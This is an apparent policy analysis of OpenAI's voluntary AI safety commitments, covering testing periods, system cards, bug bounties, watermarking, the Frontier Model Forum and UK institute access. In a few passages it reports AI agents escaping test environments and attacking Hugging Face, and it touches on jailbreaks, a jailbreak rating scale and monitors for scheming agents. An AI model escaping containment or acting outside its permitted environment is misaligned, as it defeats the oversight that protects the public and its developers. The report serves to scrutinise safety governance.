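In April 2025, the Financial Times cast doubt on whether OpenAI was keeping its testing commitment, reporting that the company now gave testers days to examine new models instead of months. The newspaper's sources were eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of another outlet's summary. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* recounts that GPT-4 went through six months of testing, while testers had only days for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was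 about to release. The newspaper's sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

OpenAI had earlier committed to testing specially trained versions of its models. In these tests, staff train a model further on, say, biological data to find out what a determined person could get out of it. The tests cost money and require outside experts, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. In its safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI gave a result of this kind for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was among those who raised the missing tests.

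The other complaint was that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of a model saved before training had finished, and then released something slightly different. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Outsiders could not compare them to check whether this was true.

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems at OpenAI, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It pointed out that automated tests had made its work more efficient, and that no standard requires additional training for tests. Both points are reasonable. A few days of automated testing can cover more questions than weeks of testing by hand, so the drop from six months to days exaggerates how much testing was lost. The missing results for specially trained models are a stronger complaint, because more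 automation does not explain why OpenAI would skip a kind of test it had said it would do. (It did run such tests on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released to the public in August 2025.)

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before it made the White House commitment. If the Financial Times' sources were right, it gave testers much less time afterwards, though it still complied with the commitment's text. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review of the commitments after their first year, cites Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, on the underlying problem. He said outsiders didn't know exactly what companies were testing for when they red-teamed their models, or what they had found.

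In April 2025 OpenAI also narrowed what it tests for under its own policy by dropping persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. Fortune reported criticism of the change and cited Cornell and MIT research which found that chatbot conversations were effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories. Fortune acknowledged that this kind of influence is not necessarily dangerous. The White House list requires attention to "societal risks" such as bias but does not mention persuasion, so OpenAI could drop it without breaking the commitment.

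### Public reports: late for two products, missing for GPT-4.1

OpenAI has published a system card for most of its major models, but sometimes late. GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024 and its card on 8 August, almost three months later. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, to subscribers of its most expensive consumer plan on 2 February 2025. It published the card on 25 February, the day it opened the tool to its other paying customers.

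Anyone willing to pay could use the first Deep Research release, though OpenAI could argue that it was a limited one. It ran on an early version of o3, a model much more capable than GPT-4, and customers had no system card during those three weeks. But the White House text sets no deadline for reports, so neither delay clearly broke the commitment.

The dispute over GPT-4.1 was about whether OpenAI had to publish anything at all. OpenAI launched the model in April 2025 without a system card, though it said GPT-4.1 outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. A spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that there wouldn't be a system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

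At first, only developers building their own software could use GPT-4.1. A month later, OpenAI added it to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and gave everyone the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* (2025). Heidecke defended the decision not to publish a card at that point, saying that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3 in intelligence and introduced no new ways of interacting with a model, so its safety issues differed from those of a frontier model.

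The scope clause in the July 2023 text is ambiguous. This argument works if the clause means the industry frontier on the day of release, but not if it means the frontier as it stood in July 2023.

The July 2023 reading is more convincing for this commitment, because a public report is meant to tell people about the model they are using, and a cheaper model can easily have more users than the company's best one. Jurinčić, a researcher at the security firm SplxAI, told CyberScoop that he expected many businesses to move from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, partly because OpenAI kept comparing the two in its marketing. His team needed four to five hours to write instructions that made GPT-4.1 behave securely, and he thought a less technical business would probably reuse its old instructions.

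OpenAI's own practice also weakens its case. In February 2025 it published a system card for GPT-4.5, even though the first version of the card described GPT-4.5 as not a frontier model. OpenAI soon removed that line, but the card shows that not being a frontier model does not by itself explain why another model had no card in April.

The cards that OpenAI did publish were incomplete in some respects. Wang and colleagues deducted one point because the o1 card listed safety problems without giving a comprehensive account of the model's limitations, and another because OpenAI told users what they must not do with its models but did not report appropriate uses. The omission of appropriate uses is minor, but the incomplete account of limitations is more important because reporting significant limitations is specifically part of the White House text.

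By 2026, California's SB 53 required much of what this commitment covered. It also added the deadline the commitment lacked, requiring developers to publish the report no later than they release the model. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a company can no longer avoid a report by pointing to a stronger rival. A model like GPT-4.1 would need a report if its training passed that threshold, even if it was not the company's best.

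OpenAI's more recent cards are therefore weaker evidence that it keeps voluntary promises. It published one for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, but it could not lawfully have released a new frontier model in California without a report of this kind. It deserves some credit for including unflattering findings, which SB 53 doesn't obviously require it to publish.

The public would have learned little about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face from the commitment, even if OpenAI had published its system cards on time. OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable model that it had not released. The commitment covers only public releases, so it did not require a report on the second model. Experts argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that the models may have reached a risk category in which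 OpenAI's internal policies required it to pause their development temporarily, a requirement that the White House commitments do not include.

### Protecting the weights

OpenAI has disclosed very little about how it protects its model weights, so this commitment is the hardest to judge. It has said that it built secure research environments for them, and it has described AccessManager. These disclosures earned it two points out of three, a good score for the industry, where 11 of the 16 companies got none.

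The missing point was for a programme to detect insider threats, which the commitment explicitly requires. Wang and colleagues found no evidence of one, although they cite a 2024 article about OpenAI hiring someone to investigate its own employees. OpenAI therefore probably has a programme or is building one, but a job advertisement does not show whether it is as strong as the White House text requires.

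OpenAI's best-known security failure predates the commitments. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and stolen details about its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

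OpenAI told its staff about the breach roughly three months before it made the promise, so the breach didn't break that promise. As far as anyone has reported, the hacker took no weights. But the public didn't hear about this serious intrusion for more than a year, and then only because a newspaper reported it. Nothing in the July 2023 text would require OpenAI to disclose a similar breach today.

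After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. He said the memo was part of the reason. The company denied this and disputed his description of its security. Outsiders cannot settle that argument without seeing the security arrangements.

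The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept this commitment either. The commitment concerns model weights, and agents getting out to the internet is different from someone copying the weights. The agents' escape is still a reason to doubt the company's other assurances about secure environments.

Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed public description of the defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company disclosed something on each of the three indicators. OpenAI could confirm that it has an insider programme, or let an independent auditor confirm it, without explaining how the programme works.

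### Bug bounties that left out the model's behaviour

OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, three months before the White House commitments (Pringle, 2023). It pays outsiders up to $20,000 for finding security flaws. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both available points for this programme, one of them on the grounds that OpenAI had expanded it to include model issues.

Those points are hard to reconcile with the programme's rules. OpenAI tells researchers that issues with what a model says are "strictly out of scope" unless they also cause a security problem that it can verify. The excluded issues include jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and cases where the model explains how to do something harmful. TechTarget quoted the same exclusion when it covered the programme's launch, and Transformer was still reporting it in July 2024.

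To earn the first point, a company had to offer a bounty for finding safety problems in its models. OpenAI's bounty did not cover these, though OpenAI said it might reward academic research on model safety in "very limited cases". Without the two points, OpenAI would have scored 77%, level with Google and behind Anthropic.

The exclusion did not necessarily break the commitment. OpenAI could rely on the easier option in the White House text, which was to include AI systems in an existing bug bounty, because its programme covered ChatGPT as a piece of software. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies' safety work, criticised the exclusion but told Transformer that even a bounty leaving out many model issues "arguably complies", which he blamed on the commitment's vague wording.

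OpenAI says it excluded safety issues because they usually aren't separate bugs that an engineer can fix, and often need substantial research. It instead asks people to report them through a form, and promises not to treat researchers who follow its rules as attackers. This is sensible, but OpenAI doesn't pay for reports made through the form, even though it had committed to giving people an incentive.

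The company has since moved closer to what the White House asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made GPT-5 answer all ten questions in a set on biological and chemical safety. Researchers had to apply or be invited, and their testing started in September, after the model was public.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty to the public. According to OpenAI (2026), the program covers problems such as an attacker taking control of a user's AI agent, or an agent taking harmful actions by itself. It still excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through occasional private contests on particular dangers. OpenAI decides case by case whether to pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix.

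OpenAI began offering the public a standing reward for finding unsafe behaviour two years and eight months after making the July 2023 commitments, and the reward still doesn't cover the most familiar kind of unsafe behaviour.

### Marking images, video and text

OpenAI has done better at marking AI-generated content. Since early 2024 it has added a record of origin to the metadata of images made by DALL-E 3, using a standard from an industry group called C2PA. When it released its video generator Sora in December 2024, it included the same kind of record and, by default, a visible watermark. It also developed a hidden watermark for audio made with Voice Engine, its tool for imitating a person's voice.

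These marks are useful mainly when nobody is trying to hide where the content came from. A user can remove the metadata by taking a screenshot, and social media sites often strip it automatically. The commitment calls for "robust" mechanisms, so a critic could reasonably say metadata alone isn't enough. Watermarks help because they are part of the picture or sound itself, although people can sometimes remove them too.

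The companies also promised tools for checking whether content came from their systems. OpenAI built one that estimates whether an image came from DALL-E 3. In May 2024 it said that, in its own tests, the tool identified about 98% of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images that were not AI-generated. At first it gave access only to selected researchers. The commitment requires companies to develop such a tool but not to make it public, and Wang and colleagues awarded OpenAI the point.

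The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a method for watermarking ChatGPT's writing that had been ready for about a year but had not been released. The method slightly changes how the model chooses words, leaving a pattern that a detector can recognise but a reader can't. According to internal documents, it was 99.9% accurate when there was enough text. In a company survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked their text and a rival's product didn't.

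OpenAI gave other reasons for holding back its text watermark. People could defeat it by having another model reword the text, and it might stigmatise people who use ChatGPT to help them write in a second language. Images have the first problem too, since people can remove the marks on them. The second is more specific to writing and would do real harm.

Whatever its main reason, OpenAI didn't break the White House commitment by withholding its text watermarking tool, though teachers probably wanted that watermark most. The fifth commitment covers only "audio or visual content". This left out most of what ChatGPT was producing in 2023, including the schoolwork and fake reviews that people were already worried about.

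### Research and the missing computing power

The seventh commitment, to prioritise research on societal risks, is too vague to check. But in the same month, OpenAI also promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to Superalignment, a new team working on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI never delivered that share, according to the sources in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (2024).

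Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's work to other parts of the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as the Sun Journal article reports.

OpenAI made the 20% promise separately from the White House commitments, so failing to keep it would not break them. The promise was specific enough for journalists to ask whether the team got its 20%, while the White House commitment to "prioritizing" research set no minimum amount. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for safety research because it had written the Preparedness Framework, which is more a risk-management policy than a piece of research.

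### The record on each commitment

The verdicts below are based on the July 2023 wording, including its loopholes. None is "not kept", partly because the wording is so loose that only a company that did almost nothing would clearly break it.

| Commitment | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Kept | OpenAI used internal and outside testers for GPT-4o and o1. The text sets no minimum time, so even very short tests comply. |
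| 2. Information sharing | Kept | OpenAI co-founded an industry forum, which was the only firm duty. |
| 3. Security of model weights | Cannot be told | OpenAI has described some access controls, but outsiders have not been able to check them or confirm that it has an insider threat programme. |
| 4. Rewards for outside reports | Partly kept | The original bounty covered software but excluded unsafe model behaviour. The public safety bounty of 2026 covers some of it, but not jailbreaks. |
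| 5. Marking audio and images | Kept | OpenAI marks images and video and has built a detector for its images. The commitment does not cover text. |
| 6. Public reporting | Partly kept | Most major models have a system card, but those for GPT-4o and Deep Research were late and GPT-4.1 never got one. On the narrow reading of the scope clause, it didn't need one. |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Cannot be told | The text sets no amount of research, funding or staff. |
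| 8. Society's challenges | Cannot be told | Wang and colleagues found support for research and education but no lasting effort to help citizens understand AI. The text doesn't define how much is enough. |

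## The Frontier Model Forum: what OpenAI's membership has produced

The only firm commitment in OpenAI's July 2023 promise on information sharing was to set up or join a forum. OpenAI did so on 26 July, five days after the White House announcement, when it launched the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The four companies took another 20 months to agree on how to warn each other about dangers.

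*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a blog post by Ee and O'Brien for the research group GovAI, noted at the time that Amazon, Meta and Inflection had made the White House commitments but were not in the Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, but Inflection did not. The Forum still had the same six members in June 2026, so it has never included Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer.

### Who runs it and who pays

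The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks for the Forum: to identify good safety practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum concentrates on severe dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Societal risks such as bias, which were also on the White House list, are largely outside its focus.

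The Forum is a non-profit under the American tax category for business associations. Members fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it. In the Forum's founding statement, *Our purpose*, the companies also promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The Forum's current description of its governance doesn't mention an advisory board, the size of the fees or the number of staff.

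Chris Meserole, who had run an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, became the Forum's first executive director in October 2023. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, although the law would allow it. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee that he would not argue for specific policy measures, but he advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information, including the Forum's, before creating new ones. This may be good advice, since a new institution takes time to earn trust, but it also suits the companies that fund the Forum.

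To decide who can join, the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, but under the Forum's definition it probably was one. GPT-4o was only 11 months old at the time, so GPT-4.1 had to beat only older models such as GPT-4. OpenAI's reason fits poorly with the definition used by a body it helped to found, though OpenAI can fairly reply that a membership rule doesn't determine when a company owes the public a report.

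### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about the dangers of frontier models. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says its staff had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers.

A company that wants to share a finding first has to fit it into one of three categories:

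- Vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. Jailbreaks are one example, and poisoned training data is another.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

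The company then passes the finding to other members through the Forum's confidential system. Recipients may use it only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, which the Forum set out in May 2026 in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. If Google reported a jailbreak, for example, OpenAI could train its own model to resist it or add it to its tests, but could not use the information to improve its products in other ways.

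The agreement is voluntary. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update from the Frontier Model Forum, says it "enables" members to share information, so a member that withheld a serious finding would probably not be breaking it. This is hard to confirm because the Forum has not published the full text.

No government receives information under the agreement. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies first, and in May it was still exploring how to share with governments. Meserole pointed out that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government. But each company then decides what to tell officials, even when its rivals know more. The White House commitment was to work towards sharing with both companies and governments, and the Forum has so far set up only sharing with companies.

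The Forum has disclosed one example involving OpenAI. When OpenAI produced reports on how malicious users were exploiting its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. It did the same with jailbreaks that Anthropic had found. Rivals did warn each other in these cases, but the examples are modest because OpenAI and Anthropic also published the findings. The Forum hasn't disclosed how long before publication the other companies heard, which would determine how useful the warnings were.

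A second case is less well documented. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copied their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a business blog post that cites Bloomberg. The copying method, adversarial distillation, trains a new model on a stronger model's answers without permission. Meserole told Congress that this is a safety problem because the copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. It is also a commercial problem for the companies being copied, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they would share a finding that was against their interests to disclose.

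The Forum reported in February that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It did not identify any model that a company had changed or say how many findings members had exchanged, so it is unclear how much OpenAI shared.

### Why competition law and trade secrets limit it

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging sensitive business information can be evidence of such an agreement. Customers lose nothing if OpenAI tells Google about a jailbreak. But if the two companies tell each other when their next models will be ready, or agree to delay them until both have better safeguards, they may be restricting competition even if their reasons are good.

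The agencies that enforce these rules have been fairly relaxed about companies sharing security warnings. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. But in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Meserole asked Congress in June 2026 for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, especially about distillation. Ee and O'Brien had hoped in 2023 that the White House's endorsement would ease such worries, but they evidently remained three years later.

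The third category, capabilities of concern, is the hardest to share. If OpenAI warned that an unreleased model could carry out a cyberattack by itself, its rivals would learn about the danger and how advanced the model was. A detailed account of how OpenAI discovered the capability could expose trade secrets about training or testing. The Forum acknowledges that companies share less when they fear losing a competitive advantage or facing legal liability, so it restricts what members share and how they may use it.

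In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that laboratories could coordinate on safety standards, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He worried about "moat digging", in which leading companies use safety rules to keep smaller competitors out.

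Both concerns are reasonable, but antitrust law doesn't explain all of the Forum's secrecy. Publishing the yearly number of warnings, or the text of the agreement with any sensitive parts removed, would probably not help companies fix prices or divide up a market.

### Reports, definitions and jailbreak scores

The Frontier Model Forum's technical reports are useful to people who design safety tests, but they don't reveal much about OpenAI. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), for example, describes ways of testing whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. The Forum presents it as a view of the whole field, "not a description of any single organization's methodologies", so readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI has tested its models in these ways.

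The Forum has also tried to align its members' risk categories and thresholds. Its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges that members have not agreed on a baseline for judging how much risk a model adds. The choice of baseline matters for a policy like OpenAI's, which covers only "net new" risks, because the same model may look dangerous compared with a search engine but harmless compared with last year's models.

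By February 2026 every member had published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum deserves little credit for OpenAI's framework, because it was five months old when OpenAI published the first version. The members' frameworks still set different thresholds, and the Forum cannot make members adopt the same ones.

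Its most practical publication is a scale for rating jailbreaks that help people carry out cyberattacks. It introduced this in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The rating combines four scores, each from zero to three:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools |
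| Capability scope | How many kinds of attack it works for |
| Ease of deployment | How easily someone can use it |
| Ease of discovery | How easily someone can find it |

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that capability gain matters most to the final rating, which runs from low to critical, and limits how much the other scores can change it. A jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if attackers could get the same help elsewhere, and three if it makes the model about as capable as one with no safeguards. Because this score compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, the same jailbreak could score three at first and zero a few years later.

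A shared scale could settle a common disagreement between researchers who think a jailbreak is serious and companies that think it is trivial. But this scale is a first version, and the Forum still has to find out whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on the scale until then. The scale also doesn't require a company to fix a jailbreak rated critical, or to publish the rating.

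### The AI Safety Fund

The four founders and several philanthropic donors announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million for independent research. That is about one year's budget for the US institute. The donors included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. The Forum's accounts of the Fund don't list OpenAI's contribution separately.

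The Fund awarded its first grants in April 2024. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the Fund at the time, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The Fund paid only for research on versions of models that companies had already deployed, so it didn't pay grantees to test models before release.

The second round was larger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research, a British group that studies deception by AI systems, received money to build monitors for agents that secretly pursue their own goals. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is developing tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that could lead to large-scale harm. Other grants went to universities,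 including Morgan State and Toronto. The Fund had asked for proposals in late 2024, about a year before the announcement, which is a long time in this field.

By then Meridian was closing, and the Forum had taken over the Fund. This weakened the Fund's independence, because the companies whose models the researchers study now oversee its management through the Forum's board. There is no evidence that they have interfered with a grant, and the published list includes projects that could embarrass them. However, an outside administrator would make interference harder.

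The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* states that the Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects, but does not state how much is left. If the Fund began with only slightly more than $10 million, the first round and the remaining money together cannot be much more than $5 million. Meserole told Congress in June that the Forum had "allocated" more than $10 million to research and evaluations. He may have meant that researchers had received the money or that the Forum had set it aside.

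### Members judging members

The Forum can recommend practices to OpenAI but can't impose them. It has no published procedure for checking whether members follow its advice, and none of the publications above reports whether a particular company kept a promise. Its board is made up of its members' representatives, so OpenAI and its rivals would have to approve any procedure for judging themselves.

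In *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion about AI safety research, one contributor complained that outsiders couldn't tell how the Forum would enforce the sharing agreement, "if at all". The contributor was still glad the Forum existed, because laboratories might use it to privately share sensitive safety research that their lawyers and press officers would never let them publish.

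The best argument for the Forum is that it gives companies agreed rules and a confidential system for sharing safety information. Without it, an OpenAI researcher who found a jailbreak that worked on every company's models would have to contact each rival separately, and every call would raise legal concerns. The Forum can do this job well without being a regulator, and companies might share less if it became one. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum warned that companies would hold back if joining an exchange exposed them to reporting duties.

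But OpenAI can warn rivals about threats without learning whether those rivals are careful. In November 2026, after more than three years as a member, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Its example was its September pause in training its most capable models, which it said had hurt it commercially. OpenAI would have had less reason to complain if the Forum had a working system for comparing members' conduct.

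OpenAI's role is hard to separate from the other members' because the Forum usually reports their work collectively. OpenAI helped found the Forum, pays fees, contributed to the Fund and had its threat reports passed to rivals. When the Forum released the jailbreak scale, Amazon and Google DeepMind said they had contributed. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, praised the scale and said OpenAI was "working across industry", but did not say what it had done. Anthropic had earlier published a draft jailbreak scale, which it developed with the partners in its Glasswing cybersecurity programme.

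OpenAI has done some of its recent standards work on its own. In the November statement, it proposed basing shared capability thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It also said it had decided to publish its models' progress on that measure, though it acknowledged that the figures were commercially sensitive. Outsiders may learn more about OpenAI from this disclosure than from the Forum's collective reports, although perplexity measures ability and not safety.

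### The agent incidents and the plan for another body

On 3 June 2026, the Forum published a brief on agent security. Summarising it for Congress the next day, Meserole said that models fail in ways that are hard to predict, so companies should also limit the damage by putting fixed controls on the environment an agent runs in and the tools it can use. The advice was sound, but agents from OpenAI, a Forum member, still escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July.

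By September, Google, Anthropic and Meta had also confirmed that models had escaped their test environments, according to Fladgate. All three are Forum members, as is OpenAI. The sharing agreement covers autonomous behaviour and offensive hacking, so a company that spotted an early escape could have used it to warn the others. It is not public whether any of them did. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists no update after May 2026. The announcement of the jailbreak scale doesn't mention the escapes, and the scale deals with a different problem, people who deliberately get around a model's safeguards.

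The Forum had no formal duty to investigate. In its May brief, it describes incident reporting as something companies do for a government authority, and it leaves the response mainly to the affected company. That division makes sense if an authority has the power to demand reports, but without one the public has to rely on the company that had the accident.

That autumn, the largest laboratories planned a body separate from the Forum to develop common standards. OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to build voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support". On 21 September, it also called for common measurements and incident reporting protocols in *Building standards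 for the next phase of AI*.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The Forum has never clarified how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, but the new body would do so, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report.

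The companies' model for the new body is FINRA, the private organization that regulates American brokerage firms. The comparison is generous, because most brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is supervised by a federal agency. Stan notes that the new body's enforcement powers are still undecided.

The companies originally wanted federal oversight. According to 李, the White House drafted an order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Meta's seat on the Forum's board may help explain why the companies didn't give the Forum the job, though none of the reports gives that as the reason.

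The new body may repeat some of the Forum's weaknesses. 李 reports that someone who had worked with the Forum doubted the new body would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up another organisation. Others feared that the new body would shut out smaller competitors, especially developers of open models. Its planners don't expect to assess Meta or most open-model developers in the first round, and they haven't decided whether it will test models itself or leave that to the US institute.

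## The British and Seoul summit promises and the UK institute's access to models

OpenAI's promise to show a government its models before release began in Britain. On 12 June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Neither the White House commitments nor membership of the Frontier Model Forum required OpenAI to give governments access before release.

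"Early or priority access" could include access only after release, since priority might just mean being served before other customers once a model was on sale. Sunak did not name a model, give a number of days, or say whether testers would get versions with the safeguards removed. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. The wording was Sunak's, so it is hard to know what OpenAI had agreed to.

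### What the companies agreed at Bletchley

The UK government had a chance to settle the terms in November 2023, when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the second day, OpenAI and other leading developers joined ten countries and the European Union in a statement on testing, *Safety Testing* (2023). They "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models, and agreed that developers and governments should assess risks before and after deployment. Developers accepted responsibility for testing their own models, and governments accepted an "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders tested them too.

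No company promised in the statement to hand over a model, so OpenAI could have complied without sending one to the British institute. The participants gave each government the main responsibility for models "developed within their countries", which in OpenAI's case meant the United States. Britain could rely only on a sentence preserving the responsibilities of governments wherever a model is deployed, and on a plan for governments to share their results.

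British officials described the outcome in stronger terms. In the chair's summary, the UK government wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. A minister went further in a written parliamentary answer, welcoming companies' "commitments" to work with the institute to allow testing before deployment. The joint statement is better evidence of what OpenAI accepted, since the government had an obvious interest in presenting its summit as a success. Companies may, however, have given private assurances that justified the stronger language.

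Even in the strongest British version, officials did not define the next generation of models, set a minimum testing period or require companies to supply a model version without safeguards. These details had also been missing in June.

### The dispute of April 2024

Five months after Bletchley, Politico reported that most of the laboratories had not given the UK institute access to their models before release. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models before deployment, and only London-based Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, its most powerful model at the time, without giving the institute time to test it.

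Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". It is difficult because a laboratory may settle on the final version of a model only shortly before launch, and because letting outsiders use an unreleased model creates a security risk. Still, Google DeepMind had apparently managed to arrange such testing.

The finding was more damaging to Anthropic than to OpenAI, which had released little that the institute could reasonably have expected to test by the time Politico's report came out. OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo four days after the summit, when the institute had barely opened, and did not release another flagship model until GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI has a weaker excuse under the June 2023 promise, because it was already several months old when GPT-4 Turbo came out.

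The report may also have been incomplete. At least one commentator wrote online that people at the institute and at a laboratory had privately called it wrong and said that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models. These claims were anonymous and second-hand, but they are plausible because both sides would have had reasons to keep quiet about an unreleased model.

The institute's publications from that spring don't settle the matter. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gives the results of tests the institute ran in April on models that were already public. The institute may have tested others without publishing the results.

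The earliest public record of the institute's access to an unreleased OpenAI model appears to date from 12 September 2024, exactly 15 months after Sunak's speech. That day, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and announced that it had recently formalised agreements with the British and American institutes and had given both early access to a research version of the model. That version may have differed from the one customers received.

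### The 2025 memorandum and access since then

On 21 July 2025 Altman and Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) presented the deal mainly as a way to speed up the use of AI and help Britain's economy. The first of the four sections in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is a general statement about AI's potential. Two others deal with the use of AI in government and business, and with infrastructure such as data centres.

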